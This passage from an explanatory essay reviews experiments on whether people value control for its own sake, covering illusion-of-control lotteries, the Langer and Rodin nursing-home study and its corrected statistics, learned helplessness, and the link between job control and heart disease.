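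However, a dislike of randomness can't easily explain why people paid twice as much to avoid the stranger as to avoid the coin. A fair coin is about as random as a pick between two options can be, whereas a stranger may well favour one of them. Someone who dislikes only randomness should therefore pay at least as much to avoid the coin as to avoid the stranger. Some people may be bothered by not knowing the odds with a stranger, but Freundt and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is part of losing control of a decision.

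Delegating to a coin also may not give up any autonomy, since a person who decides to toss a coin has arguably chosen the mixture. If participants saw it that way, the 33 points measure only a dislike of randomness, and the value of autonomy is the extra 34 points they paid to avoid the stranger. If they felt that the coin took the decision away from them, some of the 33 points also reflect the value of autonomy.

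Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. In the first, people would price lottery A and the three-prize mixture as ordinary gambles, with no mention of delegating. If they valued the mixture 33 points less than A, a dislike of randomness would account for everything they paid to avoid the coin. In the second, participants would learn which lottery the stranger had picked before deciding whether to pay. Delegating would then involve no more chance than choosing that lottery themselves, so only people who wanted to make the decision would still pay.

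The free-choice task by Munuera and colleagues, which used a predictable computer, is similar to the second experiment. Most people still preferred to choose, though choosing cost them no money.

### Payments and questionnaires

Psychologists usually study control with questionnaires. In the June 2021 part of the experiment, 791 participants also answered several of these, and none of their scores correlated significantly with what they paid to choose.

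| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Locus of control | Whether her own actions or outside forces determine her life | 0.03 |
| Index of autonomy | How free she feels to run her daily life | 0.01 |
| Self-efficacy | How confident she is that she can handle problems | 0.05 |
| Desirability of control | How much she likes to be in charge | 0.06 |
| World Values Survey question | How much choice and control she has over how her life turns out | 0.06 |

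With this many people, a correlation much above 0.13 would be surprising for any of the five. Freundt and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing perceptions from preferences. The questionnaires measure how much control a person thinks she has, while the payments measure how much she wants to make one particular choice. The two could be positively related, because someone who believes her actions matter has more use for choices, or negatively related, because someone who feels powerless may want choices more.

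This explanation works for locus of control and self-efficacy, but not very well for desirability of control. In that questionnaire, people report directly whether they enjoy making their own decisions and whether they wish they could push daily decisions off on someone else. If the payments measure a general taste for choosing, people who say they enjoy deciding and don't want to hand decisions off should pay more. Freundt and colleagues found a hint of this in an analysis of median payments, but it disappeared after they controlled for age, gender, nationality and other characteristics. Similarly, in Owens and colleagues' quiz experiment, people who said they liked control were no more likely to bet on themselves.

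The questionnaire may be too broad, as it also includes questions about leading groups, giving orders and taking part in politics, which have more to do with power over others. Its scores may also reflect the practical benefits of choosing, which the lotteries removed. Or the payments may be too noisy or too specific to lotteries to measure a person's general attitude to control well. In that case, a person's payment wouldn't predict well which decisions in her own life she would be willing to hand over.

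A few results suggest that how much people pay to choose is related to their attitudes outside lotteries. In *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, an early version of the study, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) reported that people who paid more to choose were also more opposed to Covid-19 restrictions, although the statistical evidence was weak. In the nine-country study, Freundt and Herz found that people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more had a stronger preference for choosing. These measures concern what people value, whereas locus of control and self-efficacy concern what people believe they can influence.

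## Lottery tickets and dice: does the wish for control rest on an illusion?

Freundt and colleagues gave each participant two lotteries that she liked equally, so picking one herself couldn't improve her prospects. She may still have thought that it would. Many people prefer to pick their own lottery numbers, even though every number has the same chance. If participants pay to choose because they mistakenly expect better luck that way, they value control instrumentally rather than intrinsically.

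This suspicion leads to a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a desire comes from an error and so deserves no weight:

1. People overrate how much their own choices influence what happens to them.
2. They want to choose because they expect choosing to bring better outcomes.
3. So they would stop wanting to choose if they learned that it made no difference.

In the earlier notation, the argument is that $d$ is zero and that people pay only because they wrongly believe $B$ is positive when it is zero. If they also want to choose for other reasons, correcting this mistake would reduce what they pay, but not to zero.

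### The office lottery

The evidence for the first premise goes back to *The Illusion of Control* (1975), in which the psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds justify. She thought people carry over habits from games of skill, where it helps to choose carefully and size up an opponent. Competition, choice, familiarity and involvement might therefore make people feel confident even when only luck matters. In one experiment, participants cut cards against a competitor who seemed either confident or nervous.

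Her best-known experiment was a lottery for office workers, with football players pictured on the tickets. Clark and Wohl (2021) recount that 27 workers chose their own $1 ticket, while the experimenter gave another 26 workers tickets that matched the chosen ones. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked the workers to name a price.

Workers who had chosen their lottery ticket asked for $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had not chosen asked for $1.96. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) describe the study and note that the choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

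The prize was the $53 from ticket sales, so each ticket was worth $1 on average. A worker who cared only about average winnings would ask for $8.67 if she thought she had a 16% chance of winning, but her real chance was just under 2%. It seems unlikely that picking a football player made office workers that optimistic, so the price probably reflects something besides their beliefs about the odds.

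In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) suggest two reasons, other than an illusion of control, why choosers may have valued their tickets more. They may have picked a player they liked and wanted to keep the card. Matching the tickets doesn't rule this out, because a fan who picks her favourite player will value the card more than a colleague who happens to receive the same one. Choosers may also have feared regret, since selling a ticket they had picked themselves and then seeing it win would be particularly painful. A worker could have either motive while knowing her exact chance of winning.

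Two meta-analyses, by Presson and Benassi in 1996 and by Stefan and David in 2013, pooled later experiments and found an illusion of control on average. Pooling helps with small samples such as Langer's, but it can't correct a flaw the experiments share. If choosers usually end up with options they like better or have more faith in, the pooled results will show a gap between choosers and non-choosers whether or not choosing creates an illusion.

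### Does choosing make people feel luckier?

Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm the illusion of control. They ran 17 experiments, mostly online, with 10,825 people and registered their plans in advance.

In the first experiment, participants either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. Both groups rated their chance of winning at about 5.5 on a nine-point scale. In another experiment, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choosing still made no difference when the odds were hard to work out or when participants didn't know them.

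To check that bets were a sensitive enough measure, Klusowski and colleagues ran a version in which choosing sometimes improved the chance of winning. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20.

When Klusowski and colleagues asked for probabilities, people who had chosen did give higher estimates than people who had not. In one experiment, participants saw three identical-looking boxes, one of which contained a dollar. Those who had chosen a box gave it a 35.6% chance of holding the dollar on average, while those who had received one at random gave theirs 32.1%.

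This looks like Langer's illusion, but it could happen even if choosing a box didn't change anyone's beliefs. Suppose a quarter of participants already think the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, while everyone else thinks all three are equally likely. If participants can choose, the believers take the middle box, and the average estimate for a chosen box is 37.5%. If the computer assigns the boxes at random, the believers get the middle one only a third of the time, and the average estimate is 33.3%.

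In their last two experiments, Klusowski and colleagues therefore also asked some participants for estimates before they had a box. They looked at each participant's estimate for the box she considered most likely to win, whether or not it was hers. If choosing makes people more optimistic, this estimate should be highest among those who have just chosen.

| | Before getting a box | After choosing a box | After receiving a box at random |
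|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (599 people) | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Second experiment (598 people) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

The choosers' estimates were the lowest in both experiments, although most of the differences could be due to chance.

Monson and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 3,064 people. The share who thought that the boxes had unequal chances was 22.0% among those who chose a box, 22.2% among those who received one at random and 20.7% among those who didn't yet have one. They calculated that the data favoured no effect of choosing by 50 to 1 when they compared choosers with people who received a box at random, and by 22 to 1 when they compared choosers with people who didn't yet have one.

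These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that choosing creates an illusion of control, at least in simple lotteries. Neither team tested Langer's other cues, such as competition or familiarity. Participants also made only one quick choice, for a dollar at most. Monson and colleagues accept that a longer or more absorbing task might produce a different result.

### Lucky boxes

However, the debunking argument can hold even if choosing doesn't create the illusion. In the experiments that asked about every box, between about a sixth and a third of participants believed that some boxes were luckier than others. In the later of these experiments, they believed this even after the experimenters had told them that all the boxes had the same chance. A participant with this belief has a reason to want to choose, because she can take a box she thinks is lucky, but she would lose that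 reason if she learned that the boxes were equal.

This mistake differs from the one Langer described. According to *Deployment of Personal Luck*, Langer's illusion combines two errors: thinking that a chance event is controllable and thinking that one can control it oneself. A participant who believes in a lucky box needn't make either error, since she may think the box would be just as lucky if somebody else picked it. Monson and colleagues found that such beliefs were more common among people who believed in fate and horoscopes, and among those with more serious gambling problems.

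The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form: a minority of people overrate what they would gain by choosing. But most participants in these experiments thought every box had the same chance, and the argument can't explain why people like them would want to choose.

One experiment by Klusowski and colleagues suggests that people sometimes prefer not to choose. The experimenters showed participants four identical-looking chocolates and told them the flavours might differ. Of the 152 participants asked whether they would like to pick one or receive one at random, 69% preferred a random one.

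This result counts against the view that people always enjoy choosing. In the free-choice tasks, where people could learn about the images, participants took the free route about two-thirds of the time. Perhaps people get little from a choice that is unrelated to their preferences. Similarly, when Shoval and colleagues asked people to open boxes as randomly as possible, fewer than half wanted to go on choosing afterwards.

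### Underrating control

People have no influence over lotteries or dice, so any mistake they make about how much control they have must be an overestimate. Collins makes this point in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, where he describes an experiment by Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) that varied how much control participants had in a mouse-clicking task. Participants overestimated their control when they had none or 15%, underestimated it when they had 85%, and got it about right when they had complete control.

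This is what would happen if people were simply unsure how much control they had and stayed too close to the middle of the scale. Suppose a person's estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = 0.8 \times \text{true control} + 0.2 \times 50\%.$$

She will put her control at 10% when she has none, at 22% when she has 15% and at 78% when she has 85%. (The formula also gives 90% for complete control, which Gino and colleagues' participants judged more accurately, presumably because it is easy to recognise a button that always works.)

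*Illusions of Control* gives the example of people who press the "close door" button in a lift, although in most buildings it does nothing. But pressing it takes so little effort that it is sensible even for a passenger who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that it works. Her behaviour therefore doesn't show that she overrates her control by much, if at all.

If people underrate their influence when they have a lot of it, correcting their mistakes would sometimes make them want more control. For example, an employee who thinks her savings rate hardly affects her pension may be happy to let her employer set it, but may want to set it herself once she sees the figures. The debunking argument therefore works at best for decisions over which people have little influence, and people have more than a little influence over many of the decisions they care about.

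The finding needs an independent replication. Researchers have questioned the data in several of Gino's other papers, though she denies misconduct. This paper has an entry on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who collected the data for papers she co-wrote, but an entry is not evidence of a problem with the data.

### Paying to roll the die

The second premise is about why people want control. If they want it because they expect to win more, those who get it should also bet more.

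Charness and Gneezy, in *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes* (2010), asked participants how much to put into a risky investment whose success depended on a die roll. Some participants rolled the die themselves, some watched the experimenter roll it, and others could decide who rolled. When rolling was free, 68% wanted to do it themselves. When it cost 50 cents, or 5% of the money they could invest, only 9% did.

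The preference for rolling did not affect how much people invested, so most of those who wanted to roll apparently didn't expect better results. This counts against the second premise. But the preference is also poor evidence that people value control intrinsically, because so few would pay even a small fee to roll. The 68% who said they wanted to roll for free probably include people who didn't care but had to answer. If such people split evenly between the two options and nobody disliked rolling, only 36% really wanted to roll.

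Economists had found less evidence of an illusion of control than psychologists had. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click‘n’Roll*, suspected this might be because economists had mostly tested control over how a gamble is resolved, such as rolling the die. They tested that kind of control and another kind separately, with real money at stake, and found no illusion of control in participants' choices or in their beliefs about winning.

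### Paying for a blind choice

Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, measured what people believed about a useless choice and how much they would pay for it. Their 138 participants spent five minutes adding numbers and five minutes counting letters, and earned 10 euro cents for each correct answer. They averaged 31 correct sums and 13 correct letter counts, and 95% preferred adding.

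Participants then had to repeat one of the two tasks, determined by a choice between "Task A" and "Task B". Nobody knew which label stood for adding. Each participant stated the most she would pay, up to 50 cents, to have her own pick count instead of another participant's. She also estimated how likely each of the two picks was to give her the task she wanted.

Both chances were 50%, and most people said so. But 26% of participants thought they were more likely than the other person to pick the right label. These people would pay 26 cents on average, compared with 16 cents for everyone else.

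The mistake again seems to be about the options. Of the participants who preferred adding, 80% picked Task A for themselves, perhaps because they had done the adding task first. Only 68% picked it when choosing for somebody else. A participant who thought A meant adding might therefore have worried that another person would pick B.

However, the people with accurate beliefs are the best test of the second premise. Just over half of the participants put both chances at exactly 50%, so they can't have been paying for better odds, but they would still pay 15 cents on average. Within this group, 56% would pay nothing.

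### How much of the payment the illusion explains

Participants as a whole would pay an average of 18.8 cents for control. Sloof and von Siemens calculate that the illusion might explain at least 44% of this amount. For each person, they multiplied the supposed improvement in her chances by the extra money she could earn from her preferred task. The result averaged 8.3 cents.

This calculation assumes that people would pay the full value of the improvement they imagined, but they don't seem to have done so. Each extra percentage point of chance was worth about 1.8 cents to the average participant, because she earned about €1.80 more by adding than by counting letters. But in Sloof and von Siemens's statistical analysis, people who overrated their chances by one more percentage point would pay only about half a cent more.

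A simpler calculation gives a lower figure of about a fifth. If everybody paid what people with accurate beliefs paid, the average payment would fall from 18.8 cents to 15.1. This estimate may be too low, because careless answers about beliefs would make people with accurate and inaccurate beliefs look more alike than they are. If the reported beliefs are genuine, the illusion seems to explain between a fifth and two-fifths of the payments.

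Some participants who seemed to have an illusion of control may not have had one. Sloof and von Siemens rewarded accurate beliefs with a method that Benoît and colleagues later found encourages people who like control to exaggerate their chances. Such people would also have paid more to choose, so the illusion and the payments could appear related even if nobody had a false belief.

Sloof and von Siemens had also run an earlier version in which 114 people stated their beliefs without any reward for accuracy. People who thought they were better at picking still paid more, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the whole relationship. But on average, these participants thought they were worse than the other person at picking the right label, so the illusion can't explain any of the average payment in that version. Sloof and von Siemens trust the rewarded answers more, which is reasonable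 if people think harder when money is at stake, but the exaggeration problem affects only the rewarded answers.

They also acknowledge that they didn't vary people's beliefs, so some other trait could explain both the illusion and the payments. To test the last step of the debunking argument, an experimenter would have to correct the beliefs of a random half of the participants and see whether they paid less than the rest.

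In the shapes experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants first saw during practice that they were right only half the time, which came close to such a correction. Adjusting for their remaining overconfidence reduced the premium for gains by only about a fifth.

### Tasks that leave less room for the illusion

The blind choice between Task A and Task B was well suited to producing an illusion of control, because people cared about the outcome and had only a hunch to guide them. Several of the other experiments left less room for hunches.

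In one block of the free-choice experiments by Munuera and colleagues, the forced route always led to a win, so even a lucky participant could not do better on the free route. Participants still took the free route most of the time.

In the delegation game, Bartling et al. and Ferreira et al. found no significant link between the illusion of control and the value people placed on the decision right. The quiz bets involved real skill, so the concern there was overconfidence.

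The experiment with two equally good lotteries did not ask participants how lucky they felt. Lottery A paid 600 or 1,600 points, so each percentage point added to the chance of the larger prize was worth 10 points. To pay the average of 67 points because of an illusion, a participant who took A would have to believe that picking it herself raised her chance of winning the larger prize by almost seven percentage points. In the box experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, the largest gap between choosers and non-choosers was about six percentage points, and it seems to have come from beliefs that people already held.

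Freundt and colleagues' method also removes most of the effect of such beliefs. A participant who thinks A is the lucky lottery will demand a larger prize before she switches to B. When the experimenters offer her two lotteries she likes equally, the larger prize in B already makes up for A's supposed luck. She would have a mistaken reason to pay only if she thought a lottery became luckier because she had picked it. Klusowski and colleagues and Monson and colleagues looked for that belief in more than 3,000 people and didn't find it.

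## Nursing homes, helplessness and health

Choosing couldn't improve anyone's results in the lottery experiments, but in ordinary life it might, even in ways people don't have in mind when they ask for control. The best-known claim of this kind is that control keeps people healthy. In 1976, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported that nursing-home residents became happier and more active when they were given more decisions to make. Their follow-up seemed to show that these residents also lived longer.

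Writers who cite this research as proof that people need control often run together three claims:

1. Having control improves health.
2. Believing that one has control improves health, whether or not the belief is true.
3. People value control for its own sake.

In the earlier notation, any health benefit of making a decision is part of $B$, along with the decision's other useful results, so evidence for the first two claims is not evidence that $d$ is positive. Someone could have excellent medical reasons to run her own life without otherwise caring about doing so, or could care a great deal about it even if it did nothing for her health.

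### One speech, two floors

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that many residents of institutions were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing left to decide. If so, giving them decisions to make might reverse some of the decline.

They tested this in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, where the administrator gave a different talk on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, she told residents that they were responsible for themselves, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. They could choose a plant to look after, and could decide whether to see a film and on which of two nights. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents' happiness. Staff gave each resident a plant, watered it for them, and told them which night they would see the film.

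Residents and nurses filled in questionnaires a week before the talks and three weeks after. Langer and Rodin reported that 93% of the responsibility group had improved overall, compared with 21% of the comparison group. More people from the responsibility group went to the film, and more entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar (ten, compared with one from the comparison group).

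Residents' ratings of their own happiness changed much less. The entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness shows that the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the responsibility floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other. Only 45 people answered this question, about half of those on the two floors.

The design makes it hard to tell what caused the results. Residents on the fourth floor got a speech, a plant to care for and a say over film night all at once, and caring for a plant gave them activity as well as choice. Residents on the second floor, the comparison group, also heard a speech, which may have discouraged them from doing things they had previously done for themselves. Part of the gap between the floors could therefore be due to harm to the comparison group.

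The psychologist Stuart McKelvie (2014) re-read both papers after critics attacked them. He found no serious errors and noted that the raters didn't know which treatment residents had received. That is a strength, but the nurses worked on these floors, and on one of them nurses were watering the plants. They almost certainly noticed this routine, though they may not have known the hypothesis.

### Counting the deaths

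Rodin and Langer returned 18 months later and published their results in 1977. Nurses still rated the responsibility group as healthier and more active. By then, 15% of that group had died, compared with 30% of the comparison group. In the 18 months before the experiment, the home's overall death rate had been 25%.

There had been 47 residents in the responsibility group and 44 in the other, according to Save My Exams' *AP Psychology® Article Analysis Question 2026* (2026), a practice question for American school pupils. The percentages therefore correspond to 7 deaths and 13 deaths. To test whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance, start with the overall death rate, $\bar p = 20/91 = 0.22$. If the treatment made no difference, the gap between the two groups' death rates should be within about two standard errors of zero. The test statistic is the gap divided by its standard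 error:

$$z = \frac{0.295 - 0.149}{\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.78 \times \left(\frac{1}{47} + \frac{1}{44}\right)}} = \frac{0.147}{0.087} \approx 1.69.$$

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 9% of the time by chance. Psychologists usually require less than 5%, which corresponds to a $z$ of at least 1.96.

The 1977 paper gave a $z$ of 3.14, which would have made chance a very unlikely explanation. A year later, the journal printed a short correction. Mike Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes it as changing the figure to 1.73 and calling the result "only marginally significant". (Rodin and Langer had used a slightly different test, based on the arcsines of the square roots of the two death rates. With the rounded rates of 15% and 30%, it does give 1.73.)

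Both calculations treat the 91 residents as if a coin toss had decided each person's group separately. In fact, Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors. Anything else that differed between the floors, such as the staff, the light or an outbreak of flu, would affect one group and not the other. Statisticians allow for this with a correction that depends on $\rho$, which measures how much more alike people on the same floor are than people on different floors. With $m$ people on each floor, the standard error grows by a factor of

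$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Even a small $\rho$ matters when $m$ is about 45. The experiment had only one floor in each group, so it can't be used to estimate $\rho$, and the values in the last two rows of the table are illustrative.

| Calculation | $z$ | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 1977 | 3.14 | 0.2% |
| As corrected in 1978 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Formula above | 1.69 | 9% |
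| Exact test on the 7 and 13 deaths | – | 13% |
| Formula above, with $\rho = 0.02$ | 1.23 | 22% |
| Formula above, with $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.94 | 35% |

Even if the talks did nothing and one floor was going to have fewer deaths anyway, that floor had an even chance of getting the talk about responsibility.

Langer and Rodin picked these two floors because the residents were similar, and they reported that the home assigned rooms by availability. This makes it less likely that fitter people lived higher up, as Hall suggested, but it can't rule out differences in staff or surroundings.

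Hall goes too far in the other direction when he concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, because a result that chance could explain doesn't prove there was no effect. If we ignore the problem with the floors, the data are compatible with anything from a death rate 32 percentage points lower in the responsibility group to one 2 points higher. The clinical psychologist James Coyne is more careful, and calls any effect on mortality in such a small study "likely spurious".

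Few people noticed the correction. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, a column in McKnight's, reports that Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. More than thirty years after the correction appeared, Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) repeated the claim that fewer of the residents with plants had died.

Later experiments in nursing homes don't settle the matter because they were even smaller. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* measured self-esteem and sense of competence in two groups of 14 residents who heard similar messages, one group about their own responsibility and the other about the staff's. *The effects of a control-enhancing intervention for nursing home residents* (2009) improved on the original design by assigning individuals at random, but had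 only ten people in each group. If 30% of residents normally died within 18 months and control halved that rate, a trial would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The 1976 experiment is therefore modest evidence that a set of changes including more choice and responsibility made residents more active for a few weeks, but the evidence that these changes helped them live longer is weak.

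### Visits that ended

Richard Schulz took more care to isolate the effect of control in *Effects of control and predictability on the physical and psychological well-being of the institutionalized aged* (1976). He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups. Residents in the first group chose when students visited them and for how long. Residents in the second group received just as many visits and knew in advance when each would happen and how long it would last, but couldn't choose either. Students visited the third group unannounced, and the fourth group had no visits.

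After two months, the residents who controlled their visits were doing better than the last two groups on several measures of health, mood and activity. The residents who only knew the timetable were also doing better, and Schulz found no clear difference between them and the residents who had control. Control may have helped mainly by making the visits predictable, so that residents could look forward to them.

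With ten people in each group, Schulz could reliably have detected an additional benefit of control only if it was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Still, his experiment provides no evidence that control did anything beyond what predictability did, and Langer and Rodin's experiment had no group that could have revealed the difference.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years after the visits ended and reported the results in *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions* (1978). The two groups that had benefited declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two stayed about the same. By the end, the groups that had benefited were, if anything, worse off than the others.

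This result looks like the opposite of Rodin and Langer's lasting benefits. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the two experiments had led residents to explain their improvement differently. The talk in Connecticut encouraged residents to credit themselves, and they could keep making decisions after the researchers left, whereas the visits in the other experiment depended on students, who stopped coming.

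Residents who had known the timetable but not controlled it declined too, so the harm may have come from losing regular company rather than losing control. The decline therefore doesn't establish that taking control away from people does more harm than never giving it to them. Schulz and Hanusa worried mainly about the ethical risk that researchers could harm people by giving them something good for a short time and then withdrawing it.

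### Escapable and inescapable shock

Animal experiments separate control from its side effects much more cleanly. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's *Failure to escape traumatic shock* (1967) used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks in a harness and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group received shocks of the same length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third received no shocks.

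The next day, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box with a low barrier and gave it ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over. Six of the eight dogs that could not control the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. None of the dogs that could end the earlier shocks did this badly, and only one of the dogs that had received no earlier shocks did.

Because the first two groups received the same shocks, the pain alone can't explain the difference. (Romaniuk and colleagues, and Shoval and colleagues, matched the rewards people got with and without a choice for the same reason.) Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did had any effect, and so had stopped trying. They called this learned helplessness.

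A rival explanation was that the dogs had learned to keep still, perhaps because moving seemed to make the shocks worse, and that this habit interfered with jumping. In 1970, Maier tested this by teaching dogs to end shocks by keeping still. If the habit were the problem, these dogs should have been the worst at jumping. They learned to jump anyway, which suggests that having had control mattered more than having been active.

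Half a century later, in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman argue that their original theory of what the animals learn "got it backward". Passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and it comes from activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. An animal can instead learn that it has control, and when it does, part of the prefrontal cortex suppresses this activity.

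Much of the evidence comes from work on rats by Maier, José Amat and colleagues. Rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel were normally protected from becoming passive later. In 2005, the researchers temporarily switched off the relevant part of the prefrontal cortex during the shocks. The rats still used the wheel to end the shocks as well as before, but they later behaved as if they had never had control. In 2008, the researchers activated the same region in rats that couldn't escape the shocks, and these rats were protected.

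So in rats, control seems to protect against later passivity only if the brain registers it, and a false signal of control protects just as real control does. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the second claim, though a signal in a rat's prefrontal cortex may be very unlike a person's belief that she is in charge.

On the old theory, the original experiment implied that a person might learn to be helpless from any long run of events she couldn't influence. On the revised theory, she has to go through something prolonged and unpleasant. Passivity is the normal reaction to such an experience, and without control nothing switches it off. Letting someone else pick a lottery or a restaurant is nothing like that, so neither theory's experiments give much reason to expect it to make anyone passive.

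Having control isn't always good for an animal under stress. In a 1958 experiment by Joseph Brady and colleagues, pairs of monkeys received the same shocks, but one monkey in each pair could prevent them by pressing a lever. Only the monkeys with control developed ulcers. However, the researchers had given control to the monkeys that pressed the lever most readily beforehand, and these may already have been more prone to ulcers. When Jay Weiss assigned rats at random in 1971, those with control developed fewer ulcers than those without it. But rats developed more ulcers if they had to respond often and got little sign that responding had worked. Control may be good for health mainly when it is easy to use and obviously effective.

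### An off-switch that people left alone

David Glass and Jerome Singer's *Urban Stress* (1972) collects their experiments on how control affects people. Participants worked on simple tasks while loud bursts of noise, at about 108 decibels, came at irregular intervals. They soon got used to the noise and worked about as well as people in a quiet room. But after the noise stopped, they gave up sooner on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution, and they missed more errors when proofreading.

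In one of the experiments, the researchers showed some participants a switch that would end the noise. They said that the choice was up to the participant, but that they would prefer her not to use it. These participants mostly left the switch alone, so they heard the same noise as everyone else. Even so, they persisted far longer with the insoluble puzzles than people without a switch and found more of the errors.

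These participants had the right to stop the noise but didn't use it, so the benefit must have come from knowing they could stop it, not from making a choice or hearing less noise. People also accept a forecasting algorithm more readily when they are allowed to adjust it, as a later section describes.

Participants who believed that they could stop the noise were right, although the result is sometimes described as showing the power of an illusion. The experiment therefore supports the second claim only in part. Perceived control helped when people didn't use it, but the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if someone had pressed a dummy switch.

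The switch also had instrumental value, so even someone who didn't value control in itself would be glad to have it. Suppose a participant thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the noise will become unbearable, and that she would then pay $50 to end it. The switch is worth $5 to her before the noise starts, even though she will probably never use it. Like insurance, it also reduces worry.

Gerald Gardner came across the effect by accident. In 1978, he reported that noise stopped having harmful after-effects once new American consent rules required him to tell participants that they were free to leave. He suggested that the consent procedure had worked like Glass and Singer's switch. Sheldon Cohen's 1980 review, *Aftereffects of stress on human performance and social behavior*, found that other kinds of stress had similar after-effects, and that giving people more control or making the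 stress more predictable reduced them. As with Schulz's visits, this leaves open whether control helps in itself or only by making stress more predictable, since a person with an off-switch can also be more certain about how bad the stress will get.

### Locus of control, job control and heart disease

Experiments like these last for minutes or weeks, but illnesses such as heart disease develop over decades. Researchers therefore study these illnesses by measuring how much control people have, or think they have, and following them to see who falls ill.

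Julian Rotter published the best-known questionnaire on locus of control in 1966. Respondents pick the statement they agree with more in each of 29 pairs, six of which are there only to disguise the questionnaire's purpose. In one pair they choose, in effect, whether people's misfortunes come from bad luck or from people's own mistakes. Someone who mostly picks answers like "mistakes" has an internal locus of control, meaning that she thinks her own actions largely determine what happens to her, while someone who mostly picks answers like "luck" has an external one.

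*Locus of control at age 10 years and health outcomes and behaviors at age 30 years* (Gale, Batty and Deary, 2008) analysed data on 7,551 people born in Britain in 1970, who had answered a similar questionnaire for children at age 10. Each standard deviation towards a more internal score was associated with 14% lower odds of obesity at 30 and 11% lower odds of describing one's health as fair or poor. Because the beliefs were measured at age 10, adult illness is unlikely to have caused them. But children from richer families tend to have more internal scores, perhaps because their actions actually have more influence on what happens to them, and they are healthier for many other reasons.

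Research on job control comes closer to measuring actual influence. In *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II*, Bosma, Marmot and colleagues (1997) followed about 10,000 civil servants in London, who reported how much control they had over their work. Those who reported low control on two occasions, about three years apart, had odds of later heart disease 1.93 times as high (plausible range 1.34 to 2.77) as those who reported high control both times.

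Civil servants with little control were also in lower grades, with lower pay, which might explain their higher rate of heart disease. But Bosma and colleagues found that neither grade nor the usual risk factors, such as smoking and blood pressure, fully explained the association between low control and heart disease. They also had managers assess how much control each job allowed, and low control on this measure went with more heart disease too. So the association wasn't just due to negative people reporting both less control and more symptoms. However, the study's definition of heart disease included chest pain that people reported in questionnaires, which is easier to misidentify than a heart attack.

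Larger studies have found weaker associations. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) combined data on 197,473 people from 13 European cohorts. People with job strain, meaning high demands together with low control, had a hazard ratio of 1.23 for heart disease, so at any given time they were 23% more likely to develop it than people without job strain. The ratio was 1.43 in published data and 1.16 in unpublished data, which suggests that stronger associations were more likely to be published.

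The meta-analysis *Psychosocial work stressors and risk of all-cause and coronary heart disease mortality* (Taouk, Spittal and colleagues, 2020) links low job control to a higher risk of death, with hazard ratios of 1.21 for death from any cause and 1.50 for death from coronary heart disease.

It takes surprisingly little confounding to produce ratios of this size. Suppose that 4% of low-paid workers and 2% of well-paid workers develop heart disease over some period, and that control makes no difference. If 70% of people in low-control jobs are badly paid, but only 30% of those in high-control jobs, the risks are

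$$0.7 \times 4\% + 0.3 \times 2\% = 3.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 4\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 2.6\%.$$

The ratio is 1.31, although control has no effect. Researchers adjust for pay or occupational grade to remove this kind of difference, but these measures capture only part of what makes one person's life easier than another's. For example, they leave out savings and most of a person's childhood.

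The other main concern is prior health, since someone with an undiagnosed illness may miss promotions and so have less control. Kivimäki and colleagues checked for this by excluding all heart disease in the first three years, which should remove many of the people who were already ill at the start. The hazard ratio rose slightly, to 1.31, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for illnesses that become apparent within a few years.

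Turiano, Chapman and colleagues (2014) put their main finding in their title, *Perceived control reduces mortality risk at low, not high, education levels*. The study was observational, so it can't establish that perceived control reduces the risk. If the association is causal, it suggests that a sense of control matters most for people who have few other advantages. Alternatively, a sense of control among less educated people could be a good sign of advantages that the researchers didn't measure.

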